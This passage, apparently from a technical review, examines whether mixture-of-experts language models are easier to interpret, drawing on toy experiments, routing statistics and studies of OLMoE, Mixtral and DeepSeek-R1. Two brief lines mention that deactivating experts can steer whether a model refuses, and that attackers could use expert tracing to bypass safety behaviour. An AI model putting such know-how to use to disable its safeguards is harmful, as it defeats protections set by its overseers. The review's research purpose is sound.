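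Tracing and editing can succeed by trial and error, without a description of what each expert does, but researchers disagree about whether mixture-of-experts models make them easier. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) cites a claim that sparse routing spreads knowledge even more widely. It also cites Fayyaz and colleagues, who steered a model's behaviour by deactivating individual experts. Both could be right, because a few experts might control whether a model refuses a request while many store facts about chemistry.

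### Where the argument comes from

The earliest papers were mainly about learning. In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan made networks compete for training examples so that they would learn how to divide a task. The vowel study by Jacobs and colleagues came closer to a claim about interpretability because, according to its abstract, a very simple expert can solve each subtask. A simple network is usually easier to inspect, but the abstract does not mention inspection or editing.

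Oldfield and colleagues credit another 1991 paper, by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto, with the observation that modular building blocks often produce computations that are easier to understand than a dense layer's. That paper is about identifying and locating objects in images, but Oldfield and colleagues describe its experts as distinguishing "lower/uppercase vowels". This seems to be a garbled account of the vowel study, which is in a different paper and used recorded vowel sounds.

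Their claim depends on the number of experts. They say that an expert in a layer with few experts has to handle several unrelated concepts. In one of their image models with 32 experts, a single expert processed alligators, limousines and a quilt. They propose a different kind of layer, with many more experts and no top-k routing. They measured specialisation by image class, and for language they offer only examples from a model with 124 million parameters. Yet *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) cites them for the general observation that mixture-of-experts models tend to be more monosemantic.

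In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) are also cautious, writing that experts "may become individually interpretable" if there are enough of them and few are active at once. The paper they cite for this is one they cite elsewhere for a dataset of grammatical judgements, so the claim is best read as a conjecture. They add that many attempts to build interpretability into a model's activations have reduced performance and still let superposition back in. Earlier in the review, they warn that neurons, attention heads and layers have not turned out to be natural units for explaining a network. Experts are also units that a designer defines before training.

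Herbst and colleagues make the strongest recent claim, that mixture-of-experts transformers have "an inherent interpretability advantage" over dense ones. In the same paper, they advise treating labels for experts as tentative summaries and checking them by ablation and on unfamiliar kinds of text. They also warn that if people can trace behaviour to particular experts, attackers can use the same knowledge to bypass a model's safety behaviour.

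### Fewer features in each expert

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) makes a different argument, about computation. A dense layer computes every neuron for every token, so the model saves computation when several rare features share a neuron. If the layer computed only the active neurons, this saving would disappear.

Suppose three features each occur in 1 per cent of tokens and never occur together. The table gives the average number of neurons the model must compute per token to detect them.

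| What the model computes | One shared neuron | Three dedicated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Every neuron on every token (dense layer) | 1 | 3 |
| Only neurons that are active | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Every neuron in an expert that runs for one token in eight | 0.125 | 0.375 |

If only active neurons use computation, dedicated neurons use no more than a shared one and avoid interference. Elhage and colleagues therefore expect less superposition in mixture-of-experts models. But an expert runs as a block, so its neurons use computation even when most of them are inactive. In the table, sharing saves much less computation in the expert than in the dense layer, but the expert's dedicated neurons still use three times as much as a shared one. Elhage and colleagues call the case where only active neurons use computation "likely too optimistic". They do not recommend mixture-of-experts models as the way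 forward, but use them as an example of why competitive models without superposition might be possible. The argument also leaves out memory, which a model needs for every neuron whether it runs or not.

Another version of the argument is that each expert has fewer features to store if features that never occur together are in different experts. However, each expert also has fewer neurons than the whole layer. For example, a dense layer with 8,192 neurons and 80,000 features has about ten features per neuron. With 64 experts of 1,024 neurons each, of which 8 run, the layer computes as many neurons per token as before but has eight times as many in total. If each feature is stored once, there are about 1.2 features per neuron. With 64 experts of 128 neurons, the total is 8,192 again and the ratio is back to about ten. Most of the reduction in features per neuron therefore comes from the additional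 neurons. A dense layer of the same total size would have them too, but it would have to compute all of them for every token.

Dividing a layer into experts can still help if features that occur together share an expert. Elhage and colleagues trained a small model with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in a set always occurred together. The model represented the features within each set in nearly perpendicular directions, but the two sets overlapped. If each set had its own expert with ten dimensions, neither expert would need superposition. In the dense model, a researcher could also avoid the overlap by studying only inputs that contain one set, but Elhage and colleagues object that claims about safety have to hold for all inputs. A router that sent each set to its own expert would keep the sets apart on every input.

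### Why unrelated features may share an expert

The same experiments also give a reason for the opposite arrangement. When two features never occurred together, the small models tended to place them in opposite directions, so that they shared a dimension with little interference. Suppose each of two experts has room for only five dimensions. An expert with all ten chemistry features would suffer interference on every chemistry text. If each expert instead took five features from chemistry and five from law, it could pair each chemistry feature with a law feature, and no text would activate both. A chemistry token would need both experts, but this adds no computation if the layer already runs two per token.

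Lasy and colleagues argue that training encourages routers to do this, and call the result superposed specialisation. They also argue that a small training batch may cover only a few subjects. If a batch contained two subjects and the layer had 64 experts, an even load would require at least one subject to be spread over dozens of experts. This second reason is less convincing for a model like OLMoE-1B-7B, which trained on batches of four million tokens.

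One study tested whether each expert had one subject by using a sparse autoencoder to find the 20 features that best predicted when each expert ran, then sorting the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If each expert had one subject, its features would fall into one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. On average, an expert's features fell into 10.8 clusters in the last layer of OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

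These averages are about a third of the way from the value for random assignment to the value for a single subject, so each expert handles a mix of subjects, but not a random one. The value for random assignment assumes clusters of equal size. It would be lower if their sizes were unequal, leaving less evidence of coherence. However, treating each of the 50 clusters as a separate subject is strict, since a broad field such as medicine could reasonably cover several.

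Even an expert with a single subject could be hard to understand. An expert that handles medical text must still distinguish drugs from diseases and symptoms from side effects, and its neurons may mix all of these. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found less mixing in mixture-of-experts models than in dense networks, but only in toy models with synthetic data. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes designs that constrain the inside of each expert to make it easier to understand, for example by making the expert linear.

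Attention and the residual stream also remain shared, which limits what an engineer can conclude from tracing a wrong answer to one expert. Suppose attention brings the wrong person's name into a hidden state. The router then selects an expert that correctly recalls where that person was born, and the model gives a wrong answer. Removing the expert might remove the wrong answer, but the fault arose before the token reached the router.

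### Expert-like groups in dense layers

If dense layers already contain groups of neurons that work as units, routing may only reveal a division that would have formed anyway. Zhang and colleagues found that most inputs activate few of the neurons in the feed-forward layers of trained language models, and used this to convert such models into mixtures of experts. *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks* (Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache, 2025) does the same for image classifiers, without fixing the number of experts in advance.

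They recorded a layer's neuron activity for many tokens (image patches, in these models) and grouped tokens with similar activity. For each group, they kept the neurons whose activity varied most within it, taking enough to account for 80 per cent of the variance. A new token went to the group whose average input it most resembled, and only that group's neurons ran. If a layer showed no distinct groups, they left it whole.

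| Image classifier | Original accuracy | Right after extraction | After further training | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 72.0% | 55.3% | 69.7% | 27% |
| DeiT-Small | 79.7% | 67.6% | 78.1% | 31% |
| DeiT-Base | 81.7% | 68.5% | 80.1% | 36% |

The largest model kept 84 per cent of its original accuracy before any further training, so the neurons that matter for a token can be partly predicted from its input, even though the model was originally trained without a router. In layer 6, tokens from different kinds of image were spread fairly evenly over the groups, while in layer 11 tokens from a given class, such as goldfish, tended to go to particular groups.

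These groups are less separate than real experts. They can overlap, and they share weights, so editing a neuron for one group may change another. The immediate loss of 13 accuracy points in the largest model shows that the neurons left out contributed to its accuracy. A network with many redundant neurons could tolerate this kind of extraction without having modules in any stronger sense.

Routing during training, by contrast, gives each expert its own weights, which learn only from the tokens it receives. Routing probably both exposes structure that dense training also finds and separates it further. To measure how much separation it adds, researchers could train a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on the same data, extract groups from the dense one, and compare how much removing a group or an expert harms performance on unrelated tasks. If removing a group did no more harm than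 removing an expert, the advantage of experts would be that their boundaries are marked in advance, which saves work but does not make the computation simpler.

### The cost of reading experts directly

Sparse autoencoders, the main alternative, need a lot of compute. Sharkey and colleagues note that the autoencoder for a layer usually has more parameters than the layer itself. For the hidden states of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an autoencoder with 131,072 features would have about 1.9 billion weights per layer. Autoencoders also produce far more things to describe. OLMoE-1B-7B has 1,024 experts (64 in each of 16 layers), whereas autoencoders of the size that Lasy and colleagues trained would give more than half a million features if they covered every layer.

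Autoencoders also lose information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Studying an expert involves no reconstruction, because the expert is part of the model's computation.

These descriptions cost less to produce but are less accurate, at least as descriptions of routing. Lasy and colleagues gave a language model a description of an expert and asked it to pick out the passages in which that expert had run, which made up 15 of every 100. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of selected passages that were correct with the share of correct passages that the model found. Selecting every passage would score 0.26.

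| Basis of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages where the expert adds most, and words it promotes (method of Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Autoencoder features that predict its selection | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Herbst and colleagues had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, but their test was easier because half of the passages were correct, and selecting all of them would score 0.67. The comparison also favours the autoencoder because it tests only when an expert runs, while the method of Herbst and colleagues also uses what the expert adds. A simpler direct method, which summarised passages containing tokens routed to the expert, scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b, so the autoencoder beat the best direct method on that model by about 0.08.

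## Small experiments where the right division is known

No one can list the subtasks involved in predicting text, so when the experts in a language model divide the work strangely, it is unclear whether training failed or text naturally divides that way. In small experiments, the experimenter knows the subtasks and can compare them with the routing. The experts learn the intended division in some of these problems but not in others that look no harder.

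### Vowels, digits and clothing

In the vowel study by Jacobs and colleagues, the known right division was into two overlapping pairs of vowels. They ran 25 simulations with 4 experts and 25 with 8, training on 50 speakers and testing on the other 25. The mixtures and two ordinary networks all classified 90 per cent of the test vowels correctly, so accuracy could not be used to tell how the experts had divided the work. To show the division, they plotted the experts' boundaries from one run with 4 experts and one with 8. They did not score how closely the division matched the two pairs across all the runs.

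The right division can also depend on what the gate receives. In Nowlan and Hinton's ten-vowel experiments, the mixture that received speaker identity had a training error rate of 4.6 per cent, against 13.9 per cent for the one that received only sound frequencies. Its gate divided the speakers less cleanly than the figures for men and children suggest, sending 43 per cent of the women to a third expert, 29 per cent to the children's expert and 18 per cent to the men's.

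Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023), in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, had less success with images. They trained five small experts on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, expecting each expert to take about two digits, but the gate used only three experts. They then trained six experts on the digits 4 to 9 and six kinds of clothing from a similar dataset, FashionMNIST. One expert ended up with both clothing and digits. They calculated the loss from the blend of the experts' class probabilities. If they used the usual logarithmic loss for classification, it would have the same form as the 1991 mixture error, which would mean that competition between experts did not prevent the failure.

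An odd division might still be good, so they compared it with one they had designed. They trained each expert on only two classes, froze the experts, and trained a gate to choose among them. The gate learned to send each class to its expert. Then they froze this gate and trained new experts with it. They did the same with a gate from ordinary joint training, so the final models differed only in how the gate divided the images.

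| Data | Test error, gate from joint training | Test error, gate with the designed division |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 12% | 8% |
| Digits and clothing | 15% | 10% |

Joint training had missed a better division that the gate was able to represent. Krishnamurthy and colleagues think the gate settles early on a poor division and then reinforces it. The designed division paired 2 with 4, and coats with sandals, although they call it intuitive. Its main advantage may have been that it gave every expert two classes. The first hidden layer of each digit expert had only five units, so three experts may have had too little capacity for ten digits. The experiment is good evidence that an even division helps small experts, but it does little to show that a meaningful division helps them.

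They proposed two remedies. One is an attentive gate, which scores each expert by comparing the gate's hidden activity with the expert's, so the choice depends on what each expert has computed from the image. All the experts therefore have to run before the gate can choose. The other is a similarity penalty. For a batch of $N$ images and $M$ experts, where $p(e|x)$ is the share that the gate gives to expert $e$ on image $x$, it is

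$$\mathcal L_s = \frac{1}{N^2-N}\sum_{x,x'} \|x-x'\|^2\Big[\frac{\beta_s}{M}\sum_e p(e|x)\,p(e|x') \;-\; \frac{\beta_d}{M^2-M}\sum_{e\neq e'} p(e|x)\,p(e'|x')\Big]$$

The first sum raises the loss when two images go to the same expert, and the second lowers it when they go to different ones. Both effects grow with the squared distance between the images' pixels, and $\beta_s$ and $\beta_d$ set their strength.

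The table compares these remedies with a standard balancing penalty on MNIST and CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The effective number of experts is $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy in bits of the average shares the gate assigns to the experts. It equals the total number of experts when the gate uses them all equally.

| Gate and penalty | MNIST error | Effective experts (of 5) | CIFAR-100 error | Effective experts (of 20) |
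|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.8% | 4.5 | 46.0% | 2.0 |
| Ordinary, balancing penalty | 3.2% | 5.0 | 48.3% | 15.8 |
| Ordinary, similarity penalty | 2.9% | 4.7 | 45.7% | 2.4 |
| Attentive | 3.3% | 4.2 | 45.0% | 4.5 |
| Attentive, similarity penalty | 3.2% | 5.0 | 45.1% | 10.2 |

For these MNIST models, Krishnamurthy and colleagues used 60,000 training images and reported the run with the lowest training error out of ten. Under these conditions the ordinary gate used its experts fairly evenly, so the earlier failure on MNIST was not inevitable. On CIFAR-100 it used only about two of its 20 experts, yet its error was within about a point of the attentive gate's. Spreading the images over nearly 16 experts raised the error slightly. These results do not support the paper's general conclusion that sensible divisions perform better.

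When the model had 15 experts for ten digits, it left the surplus experts idle under the similarity penalty but used all of them under the balancing penalty. However, the similarity penalty partly determines how the model divides the inputs, because it rewards sorting them by pixel distance whatever the task.

### Learned routing against perfect routing

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), avoided arguments about what counts as a sensible division by generating data from explicit rules. In their simplest task, the input is two random numbers and a rule $c$, and the answer is

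$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

If rule 1 is $x_1 + x_2$ and rule 2 is $x_1 - x_2$, the correct output for the input (3, 1) is 4 under rule 1 and 2 under rule 2. The experiments used between 2 and 32 rules and always as many experts as rules, so a perfect division gives each rule its own expert. They also included versions of the task for attention layers and recurrent networks, with about 20,000 trained models in all. Every training step used new data, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the results.

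They measured idle capacity and specialisation separately. For $R$ equally common rules, let $p(m)$ be the average share of expert $m$ and $I(m;r)$ the mutual information between experts and rules, which is how much knowing the rule reveals about the expert. Two of their scores are

$$C = \frac{R}{R-1}\sum_m \max\Big(0,\ \frac1R - p(m)\Big), \qquad S_{\text{IMI}} = 1 - \frac{I(m;r)}{\log R}$$

Both $C$ and $S_{\text{IMI}}$ are 0 in the ideal case. Suppose there are four rules, and experts 1 and 2 handle one rule each, expert 3 handles none and expert 4 handles two. The shares are 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0.5, so $C$ = 4/3 × 0.25 = 0.33. The mutual information is 1.5 bits out of a possible 2, so $S_{\text{IMI}}$ = 0.25. If all four experts instead contributed equally to every rule, $C$ would be 0, but $S_{\text{IMI}}$ would be 1, the worst value.

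| Design | Share of experiments in which it performed best |
|---|---|
| Experts with the correct rule assigned to each | 61.4% |
| Experts whose shares depend only on the rule | 20.5% |
| Single network | 10.8% |
| Experts whose shares depend on the whole input | 7.3% |

Ordinary learned routing (the last row) beat the single network in 59.6 per cent of experiments. The correct assignment helped most when there were many rules, and learned routing was also furthest from the correct assignment in those cases. With only a few rules, a single network often did as well.

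The gate in the second row received only the rule, so it had to learn just a table with at most 32 entries. It still came only slightly closer to one expert per rule than the gate that received the whole input. The gate had all the information it needed, so the difficulty lay in training. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear networks, likewise stresses that a modular design does not guarantee specialised modules.

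These models had no top-k selection and no load-balancing loss. Mittal and colleagues suggest adding such a loss as one possible remedy. In the regression tasks, the training loss was computed on the blend of all the experts' outputs. Jacobs and colleagues had blamed this arrangement for making experts share cases. The results are therefore stronger evidence against blended experts than against the sparse layers in language models.

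### When experts and human labels disagree

Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, tested whether human labels are the best way to divide a task. They used 350,000 sketches from the QuickDraw dataset, with equal numbers of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. A shared encoder compressed each sketch to 32 numbers, a router used these numbers to choose among experts, and the experts redrew the sketch from them. All the experts contributed during training, with penalties that encouraged even use and confident choices, but only the top expert ran afterwards. A comparison model routed sketches by label, with one expert per category.

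Free routing gave a reconstruction error of about 15.7 with seven experts, compared with 16.6 for the five experts assigned by label. Part of that gain could come from the two extra experts, although free routing also did better at most other numbers of experts. The routing had a correlation of 0.802 with the labels. Where the two differed, the routing often made sense for redrawing the sketches. For example, cats drawn as simple faces went to the expert for faces. In a model with 23 active experts, different experts handled horizontal, vertical and slanted pencils. The dataset has no labels for these groups, but they are easy to name. Other groups are not easy to name. The sketches shown for one expert include cats, a face, snowflakes and a pencil.

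A further test supports the idea that similar inputs make an expert's task easier. One network had an error of 24.0 when trained on all five categories, but averaged 18.4 when trained on a single category with the same total number of sketches.

Nikolic and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the 32 numbers. The classifiers predicted the expert with 93.4 per cent accuracy and the label with 85.1 per cent, which they take as a sign that experts follow the natural structure of the data. However, the router takes the same 32 numbers as input, and training pushes it towards confident choices while shaping the encoder. The expert should therefore be easy to predict from those numbers whether or not its sketches form a natural group. About half the available experts stayed inactive despite the balancing penalty.

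### Superposition inside small experts

An expert with a sensible set of inputs may still mix its features internally. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* measures this mixing by extending the small dense models of Elhage and colleagues. Each input has $n$ numbers, and each number is a feature that is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The router picks the top $k$ experts, and each compresses the input to $m$ numbers and tries to restore it:

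$$h^e = W^e x, \qquad \hat x^e = \text{ReLU}\big((W^e)^\top h^e + b^e\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The column $W_i^e$ is the direction that expert $e$ gives to feature $i$, and its length shows how strongly the expert represents that feature. The share of a dimension that the feature has to itself is

$$D_i^e = \frac{\|W_i^e\|^2}{\sum_j \big(\hat W_i^e\cdot W_j^e\big)^2}$$

where $\hat W_i^e$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. A value of 1 means that no other feature overlaps with this one. The paper calls such features monosemantic, but they may still be spread over several neurons, so the neurons themselves can remain polysemantic.

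Suppose there are three features, A, B and C, and two dimensions in total. A dense layer can place the features 120 degrees apart. Two experts with one dimension each could put A and B in opposite directions in expert 1 and represent C alone in expert 2. Both experts could also represent B, so that expert 1 has A and B in opposite directions and expert 2 has B and C.

| Arrangement | A | B | C | Sum |
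|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| B in expert 1 only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| B in both experts | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

Adding up totals across experts can hide superposition. When both experts represent B, its total is 1, the same as for a feature with its own dimension, even though B shares a dimension in each expert.

Routing also changes the kind of error. Features in different experts do not interfere, but when only one expert runs, the features in the other are unavailable. Suppose A is present at strength 1 and C at 0.8, the biases are zero, and the router sends the input to expert 1. If B is in expert 1 only, that expert restores A exactly but loses C, for a squared error of 0.64. The dense layer restores A as 0.6 and C as 0.3, for a squared error of 0.41.

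The main comparison used models with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions in total. The researchers compared a dense layer with 4 experts of five dimensions ($k=1$), 10 experts of two ($k=2$) and 20 experts of one ($k=5$). The dense layer stored the most features per dimension, and the mixtures stored fewer as the number of experts rose. The dense layer also had the lowest reconstruction error at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. The mixtures had less superposition partly because they stored fewer features, stopping at roughly one per dimension. In this comparison, the cleaner representation came with higher reconstruction error, whereas the abstract suggests that interpretability may come "without sacrificing performance".

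This comparison does not test sparser routing, because the active fraction stayed between 20 and 25 per cent while the number and size of the experts changed. The measure of features per dimension is also ambiguous when several experts run:

$$\frac1k\sum_e p_e\,\frac{\|W^e\|_F^2}{m}$$

Here $\|W^e\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W^e$. Dividing by $k$ is correct if $p_e$ is the probability that expert $e$ runs, because these probabilities add up to $k$. But the paper also describes $p_e$ as the expert's average gate weight, and gate weights add up to 1. In that case the formula would lower the result for 10 experts by a factor of two and the result for 20 experts by a factor of five, with no change in the features. The comparison between the dense layer and four experts is unaffected, because $k=1$ in both.

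Another set of experiments did make routing sparser. The models had two or three features and one to three experts of fixed size, with only one expert running on each input. The researchers varied how often features occurred and how important the last one was. The dense models switched abruptly between ignoring that feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. With more experts the changes were mostly gradual, and one expert moved towards representing only the most important feature. But each added expert also added dimensions, so the lower superposition might come from greater capacity rather than sparser routing. Varying $k$ while keeping the number and size of the experts fixed would separate the two explanations.

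### Initialisation and the definition of specialisation

The router's starting weights strongly influenced which features each expert represented cleanly. With 20 features and four experts of five dimensions each, the researchers set each expert's row in the router to favour chosen features. An expert whose row favoured one feature ended up representing only that feature cleanly, while an expert whose row favoured five kept only the most important of them, and in some cases none. When all features were equally important, every expert stored them in superposition, although the features its row had favoured overlapped less than that expert's average feature.

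The stated setting for these runs is $S=0.1$, so each feature is present in 90 per cent of inputs. Dense toy models also have little superposition when features occur that often, so something other than routing may have kept the features apart. A larger test used 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions, with 100 models for each way of initialising the router. The last three columns cover experts with exactly one monosemantic feature.

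| Router's starting weights | Experts with no monosemantic feature | Monosemantic features per expert | Use on all inputs | Use when its feature is present | Use when only its feature is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | 0.7 | 9.6% | 17.9% | 67.2% |
| Set to chosen features | 34% | 1.0 | 10.0% | 23.9% | 100% |

Even with the favourable start, an expert with ten dimensions had on average only one feature to itself. A language model's developer could not choose such a start directly, because no one knows the model's features before training.

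Based on these results, the researchers propose calling an expert specialised if the router sends it inputs that contain only certain features and it represents those features with relatively little overlap. When one expert runs per input, expert $i$ receives $x$ if $(r_i - r_j)\cdot x > 0$ for every other expert $j$, where $r_i$ is its row in the router. Multiplying $x$ by a positive number does not change this condition, so a feature on its own goes to the same expert at any strength. With several experts per input, the regions of inputs sent to each expert have a more complicated shape, and the researchers say the definition may no longer apply.

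This is a better test for interpretability than balanced load, which a random router would pass. But it needs a list of features, and it can miss experts that handle combinations. The researchers trained three small models with two features and three experts each. In the best one, the first expert ran when only feature 1 was present, the second when only feature 2 was, and the third when both were. The third expert has a clear function, but neither feature goes to it alone, so it does not meet the definition.

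### From toy problems to language models

Toy experiments can prove that a clean division is possible, but the proof may depend on conditions that no real model meets. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* includes a construction that avoids superposition by giving every possible combination of active features its own expert. With 100 features and ten active at a time, this construction would need about 17 trillion experts.

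In the trained models, specialisation is more likely when the inputs form distinct groups, when the gate receives the information that separates those groups, and when training keeps enough experts in use. None of these experiments can show how often language models meet these conditions, because the features in text are unknown, depend on one another and differ greatly in frequency.

The failures do not necessarily apply to current language models either. Most of these models use top-k selection and some form of load balancing, but the first experiments of Krishnamurthy and colleagues and those of Mittal and colleagues used neither top-k selection nor a load-balancing loss.

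## Which inputs go to which experts in trained language models

There is no known correct way for a trained language model to divide inputs among its experts, so researchers record which experts run on which text and compare the counts with familiar categories such as subjects, languages and individual words. These counts measure only routing specialisation. Findings differ on whether routing follows a token's identity or its meaning and subject, and one study from January 2026 reports that almost the same experts process text on every subject.

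### Early reports

Some early studies of multilingual models found experts that mainly served particular languages, as *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Studies of general language models found little division by subject, and *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) summarises several of them. The OpenMoE team (2024) found no coherent pattern by topic, language or task, but found that particular kinds of token, such as special characters and auxiliary verbs, tended to go to particular experts. The ST-MoE (2022) and Mixtral (2024) teams reached similar conclusions. The OpenMoE team called the pattern context-independent specialisation, meaning that a token goes to much the same experts whatever text surrounds it.

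Olson and colleagues suggest that these models, with 8 to 32 experts per layer, had too few experts to divide the inputs finely. However, a model with few experts can still visibly divide text by source. *ReMoE* (2024) compares two small models with eight experts per layer on text from six sources. In the model with an ordinary router, most experts received a roughly equal share of every source. In the model with a different kind of router, one expert in a middle layer received more than half of the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and Stack Exchange, and a much smaller share of those from the other three sources.

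### Scores for domains and for words

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, gave the two kinds of specialisation matching definitions. For an expert $E$, a domain $D$ (a source of text, such as arXiv) and a token $x$ from the vocabulary,

$$\text{Domain}(E,D) = \frac{N_{E,D}}{N_D}, \qquad \text{Vocabulary}(E,x) = \frac{N_{E,x}}{N_x}$$

$N_D$ is the number of tokens from the domain and $N_{E,D}$ is the number of those that the router sends to the expert. $N_x$ and $N_{E,x}$ are the same counts for all occurrences of one token. In an invented layer with four experts, one of which runs per token, chance would give every score a value of 25 per cent. Suppose that expert A has these counts:

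| Part of the sample | Tokens | Sent to expert A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Web pages | 9,000 | 1,800 | 20% |
| The token "theorem" | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| The token "the" | 500 | 130 | 26% |

The expert scores 80 per cent for scientific papers, but 1,800 of its 2,600 tokens come from web pages. Both scores measure the share of a category's tokens that go to the expert. A label for the expert should instead be based on the share of its tokens that come from the category, which also depends on how common the category is.

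In OLMoE-1B-7B, each token goes to 8 of the 64 experts in a layer, so by chance an expert would receive 12.5 per cent of the tokens from any source. Muennighoff and colleagues found that many experts received far more or far less than this share of the tokens from distinctive sources. One expert in the first layer received nearly all arXiv tokens. If arXiv supplied 1 per cent of all text and this expert had an average load, arXiv would make up only about 8 per cent of its inputs (0.01 / 0.125). Tokens from C4, a general collection of web pages, were spread much more evenly across experts. The same measurement on Mixtral-8x7B gave values close to chance in every layer and domain, which agrees with the earlier report on that model.

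The vocabulary scores are based on only the highest-scoring expert for each token in a random sample of C4, and exclude tokens with fewer than ten occurrences. The table shows some of the highest scores for four experts in layer 7, where chance is 1.6 per cent. The last column uses the next token, the one the model is about to predict.

| Expert | Current token | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | "Jesus" 98%, "God" 90%, "pray" 81% | "glory" 72%, "Christ" 65% |
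| 37 | "Sunday" 100%, "Christmas" 100%, "rugby" 100% | "days" 91%, "month" 88% |
| 3 | "brother" 91%, "daughter" 78%, "husband" 70% | "mother" 35%, "girl" 28% |
| 4 | "sq" 89%, "PCR" 46%, "median" 41% | "GHz" 71%, "pixels" 56% |

These groups are easy to name, but the lists contain only the highest-scoring tokens and leave out each expert's other inputs. A rare token may also score highly because a single web page repeats it. Another expert's list includes "pills", "login", "password" and "Essay", which have no subject in common. They might all come from spam pages, and if so, the expert's inputs have a common source that sorting them by subject would miss.

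The two scores are related. Expert 4, which specialises in units of measurement, is often active on arXiv and GitHub text and rarely on books. Expert 3, which specialises in family words, is among the three most active experts in its layer on books. Muennighoff and colleagues note that word frequencies differ between domains, so an expert's preference for books could partly be a preference for words like "brother". They also found that vocabulary scores rise in later layers, where routing is more closely related to the predicted next token than to the current one.

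They take the domain scores as a sign that the experts' knowledge overlaps little, but routing alone doesn't show this, because experts that receive different inputs may still have similar effects. They also found that few pairs of experts in a layer often run on the same token, and suggest that this too may indicate little redundancy. But near-duplicate experts would also rarely run together if they divided the tokens between them.

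### One word in two contexts

Researchers can separate the effects of a token's identity and its context by keeping the word fixed and changing the text around it. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives a small example, comparing "bank" after "muddy river" with "bank" after "The central" in a model with 1,024 experts per layer. The Jaccard overlap between the two sets of active experts (the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one) was 14, 14 and 33 per cent in the first three routing steps. The few shared experts mostly served grammatical words.

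One word proves little, but Olson and colleagues ran a similar test on 1,000 pairs of sentences from a dataset called Words in Context. In some pairs a word has the same sense in both sentences, and in others it has different senses. Each prompt asked for a definition of the word in its context, so the two prompts in a pair differed only in the example sentence. They compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that runs 8 of 256 routed experts per token, with two versions of Mixtral, which run 2 of 8. Because two random choices from eight experts overlap more often, they corrected for chance:

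$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{observed} - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

Two sets of $k$ experts drawn at random from $N$ have an average of $k^2/N$ experts in common, which is 0.25 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.5 for Mixtral. After correcting for this chance overlap, sharing four of eight experts in DeepSeek-R1 would score (4 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25) = 0.48, and sharing one of two in Mixtral would score 0.33. The correction assumes that the router uses all experts equally. Popular experts would raise the expected overlap, although this would affect both kinds of pair.

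In all three models, prompts shared more experts when the word had the same sense, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. This contradicts a strict version of the token account, because the word was the same in every prompt. The test cannot show that routing tracks the word's sense in particular, since two sentences about river banks probably also share more vocabulary and subject matter than a sentence about rivers and one about finance.

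Olson and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-R1 routes more by meaning than earlier models, and suggest that this appears as models get larger. The evidence for this is limited. Their test statistic for the gap is 12.1 for DeepSeek-R1, 11.1 for the larger Mixtral and 7.8 for the smaller one. This statistic depends on how much pairs vary as well as on the size of the gap. The models also differ in their number of experts and in their training, and Olson and colleagues accept that either could explain the result.

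They also argue that some experts in DeepSeek-R1 specialise in kinds of reasoning. They recorded layer 7 while the model played a simulated science game, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states. Tokens that activated the same feature, such as "hypothesis", "analyzing" and "scientific", were routed most often to the same five experts. But some of these experts recur throughout the lists of top experts for each token. Expert 15 is in the top five for "hypothesis", but also for "walls", "formatted" and "three". Without each expert's overall rate of use, the lists don't show whether these experts specialise in reasoning or are used often on any text from the game.

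### A standing committee of experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that the busiest experts are the main story, and that specialisation by subject is much rarer than people assume. They used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains such as mathematics, chemistry, humanities, and business and law. For each layer and domain, they averaged the weights that the router gives each expert and kept the $k$ experts with the highest averages. They then computed the Jaccard overlap for pairs of domains:

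$$J(D_1, D_2) = \frac{|T_{D_1} \cap T_{D_2}|}{|T_{D_1} \cup T_{D_2}|}$$

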